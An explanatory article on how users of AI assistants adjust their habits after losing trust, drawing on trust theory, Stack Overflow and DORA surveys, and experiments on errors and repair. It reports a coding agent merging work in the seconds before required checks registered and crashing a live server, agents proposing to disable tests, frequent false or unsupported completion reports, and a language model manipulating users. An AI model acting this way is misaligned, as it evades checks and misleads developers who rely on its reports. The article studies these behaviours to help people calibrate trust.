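# How users adapt their working habits after losing trust in AI assistants

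## What does it mean to lose trust in an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that answers questions or does work on request. An agent is an assistant that also acts on its own, for example by editing files and running commands. People who run into an assistant's mistakes often keep using it but change their own habits. They check its work more, write longer instructions, restrict what it may do, or go back to doing some of the work by hand.

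Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, gives a developer's account of such a change. He was building a small social app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had written 154 automated tests for it. Automatic checks were supposed to run on every code change before it was merged into the main code. Then he noticed that some changes had been merged before any checks had run. GitHub, which hosted the code, takes a few seconds to register which checks a new change must pass, and the agent had been merging its work in that gap. Some of the checks later failed on code that had already been merged. He also found that none of the 154 tests submitted a post, the one thing every user of the app did.

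He wrote that he no longer trusted the test suite, and he had the agent measure how much of the server the tests covered. They reached 42% of the request handlers and missed 263 functions entirely. His rules file, a text file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session, had filled up with rules written in response to earlier incidents. One rule requires the agent to read the error logs before it forms theories. He kept using the agent and even had it build the measuring tool. The agent put part of that tool into the live server program, which crashed and took the site down.

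This is one annoyed developer's story, but it is useful because he kept giving the agent work even though he doubted it, so "he lost trust" describes what happened rather poorly.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will do what is wanted when the user bears the consequences. Reliance is the user's act of accepting the assistant's output or handing work over to it. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant, roughly how well it deserves the user's trust. Any of the three can change without the other two changing. For example, if a company replaces a model with a worse one, users will go on trusting the assistant until something goes wrong.

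The older literature on trust did not always distinguish between these. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on people working with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, and defined trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in this sequence and reliance comes last, so whether trust leads to reliance can also depend on factors such as workload or the operator's confidence in doing the job by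 hand. In one of their examples, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it, but has no time to switch it on.

People can trust an AI assistant without relying on it. For example, a developer whose employer forbids sending company code to an outside service may think highly of an assistant and never use it at work. Relying on an assistant without trusting it is probably more common. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, found both mismatches. The students rated human experts above AI as sources of knowledge, yet they turned to AI because it was easy to reach and they could ask it things anonymously. If convenience drives reliance to that extent, people may keep relying too much on an assistant even if it becomes more accurate, and may keep using it even if they trust it less.

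All this makes trust hard to measure. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object that software researchers, including employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, often treat a high rate of accepted suggestions as trust. Acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and how serious a mistake would be. They found the word "trust" in the title or abstract of 58 of 2,670 articles from leading software engineering venues, and few of those 58 explained what it meant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that users may accept advice merely because it agrees with what they already thought, which a count of acceptances does not show. So a change in someone's working habits is evidence about their trust, but establishing that trust was the cause requires other evidence, such as what they said or what had just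 gone wrong.

### When less trust is the right amount

A loss of trust can correct overreliance. In research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the ordinary use of automation from misuse, meaning overreliance, and disuse, meaning neglect. They used a fourth term, abuse, for cases where managers and designers automate a job without regard for the people left to supervise it. In their account, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, because people start to ignore a device that keeps raising them.

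Lee and See connected these outcomes to trust. Their diagram plots the operator's trust against the automation's capability. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and tends toward misuse, while distrust lies below it and tends toward disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a faulty navigation system and did not intervene for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted the automated controllers and rejected them. Writers on AI now mostly call the two errors over-reliance and under-reliance. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models, where the standard case of overtrust is accepting a made-up fact uncritically.

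A user's overall level of trust can be calibrated and still mislead them. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 small edits right but only 60 of 100 database changes. A user who expects it to get about 78 of 100 right on either task will waste time checking edits and let bad database changes through, even though that estimate is correct on average. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means matching trust to the particular function and moment. They also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Resolution matters a good deal for assistants whose makers replace the underlying model every few months, because a bad week with last year's model is weak evidence about the current one.

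People who trust automation more do not necessarily check it less. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. That explanation is a guess, and this is only one experiment, but the result is a reason not to treat careful checking as a direct measure of distrust.

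Baltes and colleagues take another distinction from the philosopher Carolyn McLeod. Trust is well-grounded if it matches how trustworthy the other party is, and justified if it rests on good evidence. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, as when someone relies on performance reports that turn out to be forged. Users of agents are in that position more often than they would like, because much of their evidence about the work comes from the agent that did it.

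### Ability, integrity and benevolence

A user's trust in an assistant depends on what the user believes about it. Mayer and colleagues gave three grounds for trust between people: ability (competence in the matter at hand), integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (goodwill toward that person). Lee and See adapted these for machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for).

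Applying the last two to AI is contentious. Baltes and colleagues describe a dispute among philosophers over whether anyone can trust an AI system, given that something without consciousness cannot betray anybody. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, while other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to machines. The study of working habits doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a user can hold an agent to principles such as "do not skip the checks" without supposing that it has a conscience.

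Meiklejohn's complaint fits these distinctions quite neatly. He never doubted the agent's ability to write tests, and he wrote that its tests worked and caught real faults. He objected that it wrote them where they were easiest, for whatever feature it had just built. The merges in the few-second gap are a matter of integrity. They broke no rule, since no check was blocking them at that moment, but no developer who sets up checks wants a colleague to merge around them.

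What a user does next depends partly on which basis for trust has failed. A user who doubts the agent's ability checks the code, while one who doubts its integrity also has reason to distrust the agent's own account of its work, which is the easiest evidence to get. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one, so a user who has come to value an agent only for its output may have little trust left after a run of bad output.

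### What happens in an agent session

A session with a coding agent starts with a request in plain language, such as to fix a bug. The model then works in a loop. It picks an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running a command. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next action. Before some actions, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt to get the user's approval. The user can approve actions one at a time, approve a class of them in advance, or switch to automatic approval, and can interrupt at any point. When the model has no further action to take, the agent writes a report on what it changed and whether the changes work.

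*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the developer therefore has to watch both the code and the actions the agent takes while producing it. How developers supervise those actions is hard to interpret as a sign of trust. The same study cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others, which could suggest more trust, but also interrupted the agent more often, which could suggest less. They may simply be supervising better, with fewer routine questions and more attention to the direction of the work.

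Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that a coding agent's final report is often the only account of the work a developer reads before accepting it. More than a third of the reports they sampled contained at least one false or unsupported claim. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such a claim. A developer asked an agent to re-verify "task 211" item by item, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place and that the feature worked. The developer then replied with an error showing that the database had no column for the data the feature was supposed to store.

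*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that an agent's report "is not an independent observation." It suggests comparing the code before and after the session, reading the differences, and running the relevant tests where the work was done.

### What a benchmark scores

Makers and researchers instead judge agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives the agent a description of a real problem from a public software project. The agent changes the code, and the task counts as solved if the changed code passes the benchmark's tests. A common summary of results is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes.

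Tests are precise, and anyone can run them again, but they normally don't involve a user. *RealSWE* (2026) notes that SWE-bench typically gives the agent a single problem statement and no further interaction, whereas a real developer often changes the request after seeing the first result. Some newer benchmarks do simulate the developer's side of the conversation. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain that pass@k reduces everything about how well the agent and the user understood each other to one bit. According to *Building to the Test* (2026), if an agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score also does not mean that it built what was asked for.

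An honest report of unfinished work and a false report of finished work can both score zero on such a test, but the false report can mislead the developer who reads it.

### Three ways of adapting, and who gets observed

The habits that follow a disappointment fall into three groups. Users check, they add constraints, and they take work back.

Checking, or verification, is any inspection of the assistant's output or actions before the user relies on them. It can be as simple as running the program. In *First run the tests*, Willison remarks that code nobody has executed works only by luck. Meiklejohn had good reason to measure coverage as a check on the tests themselves. Wang and colleagues observe that when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, so the user has to check them too.

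A line in a rules file is a soft constraint because it works only if the model follows it, while a hard constraint is enforced by software and holds whatever the model does. In *Claude Code* (2025), a post at microservices.io, a developer argues against approving an agent's commits (saved changes to the code) in advance, after seeing it commit work while tests were failing, or propose disabling the tests so that it could. *The Stop Hook That Won't Let Claude Lie to You*, from codingwithroby, sketches a stronger limit, a program that runs whenever the agent finishes. If the agent has written that all tests pass but the session record contains no test run, the program rejects the claim and sends the agent back to run them.

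Taking work back means the user stops delegating a task to the assistant and either does it themselves or gives it to another person. The change may last for a single bug or be permanent. It is the hardest of the three to observe because users who stop asking the assistant leave no record of a request.

Most of the evidence on all three concerns software developers, mainly because their sessions leave logs, while a lawyer who starts reading every AI draft twice leaves no comparable record. A tool called Entire.io records the sessions that developers who install it have with agents, and links each session to the resulting code. By September 2026 the collection behind *SWE-chat* (2026) held 11.6 million logged events from more than 700 projects, including over 229,000 user prompts. Tang and colleagues combined an earlier portion of it with chat histories that developers had published through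 another tool, for 20,574 sessions in all. The logs keep the prompts, the agent's replies, the file edits and the commands in order, so a researcher can compare the agent's claim that a job is done with the developer's next message. Messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure count as pushback.

The logs are also biased because they come from people who chose to make their sessions public, a group that Tang and colleagues describe as leaning toward early adopters. They leave out private company projects and don't record what happens outside the chat. A developer who is fed up with an agent may fix the code by hand without mentioning it in the chat.

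## Do surveys show that users have lost trust?

Surveys can reach people who don't appear in session logs, including those who have stopped using AI. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, runs a large yearly survey of developers and has asked about AI since 2023. It reports that the share of developers who trust AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and that 87% had at least some trust in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that more than half of all developers changed their minds in about a year. The fall from 2024 to 2025 is also probably smaller than it looks.

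### Trust in accuracy from 2023 to 2025

In each of these three years, Stack Overflow asked people how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output. They could say that they trusted it highly or somewhat, distrusted it highly or somewhat, or were neutral.

| Year | Who answered | Trust | Neutral | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | People using AI or planning to | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 2024 | Apparently only people using AI | 43% | 27% | 30% |
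| 2025 | Users and non-users | 33% | 22% | 46% |

The 2023 figures come from TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* and iStart's *Developers*, and the later ones from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). The 2025 results list only the four trusting and distrusting answers, so the 22% is the remainder. The 2024 results already include a neutral option, so its presence in 2025 does not spoil the comparison, although Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) describes the option as new in 2025.

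Over the same years, the share of respondents using AI tools grew from 44% to 62% and then to 79%. The company's headline figure of 84% for 2025 includes people who only planned to use them.

Some outlets put trust in 2025 at 29% instead of 33%, and Waters (2026) gives both figures in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*. The lower figure comes from Stack Overflow's company blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which reports a fall from 40% to 29%. Those figures match the shares of respondents who "somewhat" trust AI output, 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025, so the post seems to have left out the roughly 3% who trust it highly. Including them gives the correct total for all respondents, 33%.

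A second figure from 2025 is more misleading. According to Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), three quarters of users don't trust AI answers. The survey asked people to imagine that AI could do most coding tasks, and to tick the situations in which they would still want another person's help. 75% ticked "When I don't trust AI's answers," which someone who trusts AI nearly all the time could also tick.

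Among respondents, 66% had run into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite," 45% had found that debugging AI-generated code took more time, and only 4% had met no problems. Unlike code that crashes immediately, code that is almost right can get through a quick look, so a developer who has met it a few times has reason to check even the code that turns out to be fine.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

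Judging by the number of answers, Stack Overflow changed who it asked about trust between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents used AI tools and 37,302 people answered the trust question, so the company apparently asked only users. In 2025, there were about 26,400 users but 33,244 people answered, so at least 6,800 of the answers must have come from people who did not use AI.

In the extreme case where every non-user in 2025 distrusted AI output, about 42% of users trusted it and about 31% distrusted it, almost exactly the same as in 2024. The whole fall in trust would then come from letting non-users answer. This case is surely too extreme, because about a quarter of non-users planned to start using AI soon, and some of them must have trusted it a little. But trust among users could easily have fallen by much less than ten points.

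The same thing happened with the question about how favorable people are to using AI tools in their work. Prosus (2024), Stack Overflow's owner, reported that the favorable share fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024. It then fell to 60% in 2025. In 2024, the number of answers matches the number of people who used AI or planned to. In 2025, nearly everyone answered, including the 16% who neither used AI nor planned to. Those 16% could account for the entire rise in the unfavorable share, from 6% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

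A question on complex tasks gives a rough check, because in 2025 it had a separate answer for people who don't use AI for such tasks or don't know. With those people excluded, 34% of professional developers rated AI tools good or very good at complex tasks in both years, while the share who rated them bad or very poor rose from 45% to 49%. Opinion seems to have worsened modestly among people with experience of the tools, and this is probably a better guide than the ten-point fall in trust.

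Trust also differs between countries. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI output, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If a smaller share of respondents came from India one year, the survey would show lower overall trust even if nobody had changed their mind.

### The 2026 question

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) replaced the old question with one asking how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, but most of the answers were about when people trust it. Of the survey's 30,903 respondents, 14,304 answered this question.

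| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

The four answers that begin with "I trust it" add up to 87%, which Stack Overflow calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. Stack Overflow doesn't explain the 31%, which is lower than its own total of 33%. In the 2025 results, the only experience group with a total of 31% is developers with ten or more years of work.

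The rise does not show that opinions changed, whichever baseline is used. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" the accuracy of AI output in 2025 could consistently choose the most popular answer in 2026, since doubts about accuracy are a good reason to want to verify. The new question also has one distrustful answer instead of two, and no longer has a neutral option.

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. By that definition, the most popular answer may not describe trust, because people who rely on output only after checking it are not very vulnerable. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks, whether or not those include important decisions, gives a total of 23%.

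Another large survey shows that the share of users who trust AI depends heavily on which answers count as trust. DORA, a Google research program on software development, asks how much people trusted the quality of AI-generated output at work in the last three months, with answers from "not at all" to "a great deal," according to DORA's *Survey Questions*. In the 2025 results, summarized in Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 24% trusted AI a lot or a great deal, and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. Only 7% chose "not at all," so by the standard Stack Overflow used in 2026, 93% of software professionals would count as having some level of trust in AI.

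Stack Overflow's own announcements in 2026 also give mixed evidence. In June, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) said that the use of agents had doubled since the previous year's survey and that developers' concerns about AI code had grown. In October, the company wrote that developers place more trust in their AI tools. Concern and trust could have grown among different people, or even among the same people, if they have found safer ways to use tools that they still worry about.

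The question on favorability changed less and may be more informative. In 2026, 62% were favorable and 22% unfavorable, nearly the same as in 2025. But the 2026 respondents may have been mostly AI users, as in 2024. When Stack Overflow asked about trust, only 74 people answered that they were unsure or did not use AI, which suggests that few non-users were left, although some may have picked "I do not trust it for most work tasks" instead. If most of the 2026 answers came from users, the fair comparison is with 2024, when 72% were favorable and only 6% unfavorable. That would be a real loss of goodwill among AI users, but not necessarily a loss of trust, since someone who fears for their job may dislike a tool whose output they consider excellent.

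### The same engineers, six months apart

None of these surveys followed the same people over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) did so on a small scale, surveying professional software engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, and 95 engineers took part in both.

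In each round, a little over half of the respondents used AI daily, and 84% felt that it made them more productive. But most of them changed their tools between rounds, and the average number of assistants per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9.

Quality was their most common top concern in both rounds, though it fell from 44% to 36%. Maintainability, meaning how easy the code will be to understand and change later, rose from 3% to 19%, and was the only concern whose ranking changed by a statistically significant amount. Perhaps this is because maintainability problems take months to show up. An engineer can spot a wrong suggestion on the first day, but only finds out that the code is hard to change when somebody has to change it.

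Vella and Blincoe also asked the engineers whether AI made them spend less or more time on six tasks, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). They separately averaged the answers for creating software (designing, writing and refactoring, which means restructuring existing code) and for verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging). The verification average was higher, and the gap between the two grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points. This increase was statistically significant, although neither average changed significantly by itself.

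The average for verification in the second round was 2.92, just under the midpoint, so the engineers did not feel that AI made them spend more time on checking overall, though checking had become a larger part of the work that remained. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers may not think of looking over an AI suggestion as "testing" or "code review," in which case the scale does not measure some of the checking they do.

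The work also became less pleasant for some engineers. The share who reported that AI had worsened at least one of three things rose from 14% to 27%: the speed of feedback, the mental effort of the work, or the ability to concentrate without interruption. Worse concentration accounted for most of the increase.

The study has no rating of trust, so it can't show whether trust fell. Trust comes up only in the engineers' written comments, some of which suggest that it rose and others that it fell. One engineer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, with "a lot more fact checking." Another reported spending more time on whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. A third said the assistant had got templates completely wrong early on, and admitted to having been "overconfident in the output." If these three had rated their trust, the average might have shown no change, even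 though each of them had adjusted.

### Who answers, and who has dropped out

Respondents to the Stack Overflow survey choose to take part, and the company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and newsletter. Frequent users of the site are therefore more likely to respond, as Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledges in its notes on method. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that, for this reason, the results may not represent developers worldwide. It also notes that the 2026 survey no longer asked whether respondents were professional developers, which makes its results harder to compare with those of earlier years.

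This way of recruiting has become more of a problem because AI assistants compete with Stack Overflow. One engineer in the study by Vella and Blincoe used to take coding problems to Stack Overflow and now goes to ChatGPT first. Developers like that have less reason to visit the site and see the survey invitation. The number of respondents has dropped from about 90,000 in 2023 to 65,000, then 49,000, and now 31,000. If mainly people who are happy with AI have left, the survey will understate trust by more each year. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells "verified, technical knowledge" as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

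Surveys that question only current users can be biased in the other direction, because they miss people who have quit AI. Suppose that 100 developers use AI and 40 of them trust it. If 20 of those who don't trust it quit, the next survey will find that 40 of the 80 remaining users trust it. Measured trust rises from 40% to 50%, although nobody thinks better of AI than before. The 2024 survey is open to this error, and the 2026 survey probably is too. The study by Vella and Blincoe is also open to it, because they screened out anyone not using an assistant. They found no significant differences in things like experience, role and country between the engineers who dropped out between rounds and those who stayed. But they did not report comparing the two groups' attitudes to AI, which would show whether disappointed users had left.

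A milder version of the same problem affects comparisons between heavy and light users. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey in which 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Daily use may build trust, or people who lose trust may cut back from daily to weekly use. A survey done at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

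All of these respondents work with software or are learning to. They can often test an assistant's output by running it, and nearly half of them trust AI output when they can easily verify it. A lawyer can't test an AI-written summary of a contract this way and may have to read the whole contract to check it, so the developers' answers are a poor guide to how much people in other professions trust AI.

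## What makes users lose trust, and how does it come back?

Surveys can show that people trust AI less than before, but they can't isolate the error that reduced their trust. Researchers can do this in experiments because they decide who sees which errors and when. In several experiments, participants also bet small sums of real money. They have more at stake in a bet than in a rating, although losing ten cents on a trivia question is much less serious than shipping broken code.

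### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments predate today's language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and used application data to predict how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts for ten more students or on their own.

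Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own, but those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in the model averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 in the control group. Seeing their own, worse forecasts did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model forecast more accurately than they did. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

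Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The model's forecasts missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and participants who had heard that it was sophisticated could fairly have expected better. But they misjudged how it compared with their own forecasts, which missed by about 27 points. Even among people who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, though the paper cites earlier studies in which people relied on friends over algorithms for books, movies and jokes. This preference is compatible with the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, where the control group, who had seen no errors, also had more confidence in the model than in themselves, so people may think well of algorithms until they see one fail.

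Control over the result seems to soften the reaction. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Users of AI assistants can nearly always edit the output, which may be one reason so many keep using a tool they complain about.

### Early errors, odd errors and confident errors

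An early error seems to reduce reliance more than the same error later. In two experiments, *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that a large error soon after people started using an algorithm reduced their reliance on it substantially and persistently. A large error after long use led to a smaller, temporary drop. The difference disappeared when participants had more control over how they used the predictions. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis with experiments on legal decisions and delivery planning, likewise found that people became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system, but cautions that this tolerance isn't always appropriate.

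One small study points the other way. A conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance reports that participants found the AI more trustworthy when the error came early than when it came later, and followed its advice equally closely in both cases. The abstract raises the possibility that most participants never noticed the errors, which would matter because unnoticed errors don't reduce trust. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed a flaw in a language model's reasoning trusted the model about as much as people who saw sound reasoning. Missing steps were especially easy to overlook. Fluent explanations don't help much either. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 308 people by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, though sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

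When people do notice an error, they often judge it as they would a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had answered the wrong question. The wrong answers came in pairs that were equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a mistake a person would be more likely to make. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is understandable, while advice on baby food is baffling. After seeing the more human errors, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% after seeing the stranger errors. The chatbot answered most questions well, so its strange errors were poor evidence about its overall quality.

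Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found less evidence of this. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid 50 cents. Bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, although they did lower people's stated expectations of AI more.

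These bids also fell by less than the tool's value did. A 90% chance of 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25, a difference of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. This doesn't suggest that participants overreacted to errors, although they had some reason to discount what they had seen, because ten attempts are little evidence and they now had to write the prompts themselves.

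Confident errors damage trust more than hedged ones. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) simulated a question-answering system that gave a confidence score with each answer. For each of 60 questions, participants judged whether the answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgment. In the control group, the system was wrong about 30% of the time but gave its wrong answers low scores, and participants learned to bet more over time. Another group saw five wrong answers with high scores after the first ten questions. They then bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in the control group, and were still betting less at the end, after dozens of questions on which the system behaved normally. Their judgments also became less accurate, with 78% correct compared with 89% in the control group.

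In the betting game, one confident error had no significant effect on people's bets, but three did. Correct answers with low confidence scores did less harm than confident errors. The bets reflect trust in the confidence score as much as trust in the answer, and confident errors make the score useless for deciding how much to bet.

### What developers say broke their trust

Developers mostly say they lose trust because the assistant performs poorly. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They surveyed the students again after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program. Trust rose on average, but students who trusted it less gave incorrect code as one of their main reasons. After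 the project, many stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check or correct it. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) found that developers' trust depends on the output's quality and practical value, and on whether the tool keeps to the developer's goals.

Honesty comes up less often, although *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) summarizes an earlier interview study which found that developers consider integrity and benevolence as well as ability. Honesty may come up less partly because of the tools studied. The students mainly used Copilot for code suggestions and questions about code, so it had few chances to misreport its own work. An agent could do so at the end of every task.

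To study what happens when an agent takes such a chance, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The rate was still 31% without the first challenge, so the admission seldom ended the dissatisfaction, and in many cases the feature was still broken.

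Users often can't tell whether a false report shows a lack of ability or of honesty. Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 235 overstated what the work had achieved, and only 13 misstated the agent's own actions. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository. A developer could see that as incompetence or as carelessness about the truth, and either way would have less reason to trust the agent's next report.

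Open manipulation is a clearer breach of honesty. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measured how 488 people reacted when they learned that a language model had manipulated them while giving advice. Half of them had used an interface designed to expose manipulative tactics. Among those who had not, the advice's accuracy rating fell by about one point, and their intention to rely on it fell by 0.6. Both groups also trusted AI in general less, rating it about half a point lower for honesty about its intentions.

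### Apologies, updates and good work

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared ways to win back trust. They had 300 people classify pictures of shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI. Its accuracy was 80% for the first ten pictures, 20% for the next ten and 80% again for the last ten. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. Before the last ten pictures, the AI apologized, denied the errors, promised to do better, announced a model update, or said nothing.

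A return to good work alone restored only some of the lost trust. Announcing an update worked best, raising trust above its starting level and about 0.7 points higher than silence did in both tasks. Apology came second and denial last. All five groups saw the same accuracy and the researchers had updated nothing, so the effect came from the announcement alone.

Other experiments are less encouraging about repairing trust with words. PNNL (2025), a national laboratory in the United States, tested three repair strategies after a language model made an error in a trivia task. Trust fell immediately and recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of how reliable the answers were. Participants apparently noticed that the answers were good again but were still slow to trust the model. All three strategies did equally well.

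It may help restore trust if the assistant catches the error itself. In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted with a social chatbot called Drew that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a second chatbot posing as an expert, or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when either of the others did. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged, but they did not measure trust before the error, so the experiment shows only that trust was higher after self-correction than after the other corrections. Drew also corrected itself unprompted, whereas the agents in the cases from Yang and colleagues admitted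 their errors only after a user had found them, which is much weaker evidence that an agent can catch its next error.

According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), some research on robots suggests that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair would have. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologized after a scripted failure. People's trust in its communication recovered strongly, but trust in its competence recovered only partly. This difference seems reasonable, because an apology is little evidence that the robot can do the job.

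### Is slow recovery irrational?

A small calculation helps separate overreaction from ordinary learning. Suppose a user thinks an agent is 90% likely to be careful, with 1% of its reports false, and 10% likely to be careless, with 20% false. The user therefore expects 2.9% of reports to be false (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%). Then the agent makes a false report.

By Bayes' rule, the user should multiply the odds that the agent is careless by how many times as likely the report is from a careless agent as from a careful one. The odds start at 1 to 9. A false report is 20 times as likely from a careless agent, so it raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. An accurate report is nearly as likely from a careless agent (80%) as from a careful one (99%), so it lowers the odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.81.

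| What the user has seen | Chance that the agent is careless | Expected share of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 2.9% |
| One false report | 69% | 14.1% |
| Then 5 accurate reports | 43% | 9.2% |
| Then 10 accurate reports | 21% | 5.0% |
| Then 15 accurate reports | 8% | 2.6% |

After fourteen accurate reports, the user is still very slightly more suspicious than at the start, and the fifteenth makes them less suspicious than they were then. So a perfectly rational user can lose trust after one report and need fifteen accurate ones to regain it. The numbers are only an illustration, and both error rates look optimistic compared with the sample from Yang and colleagues, where more than a third of reports contained a false or unsupported claim.

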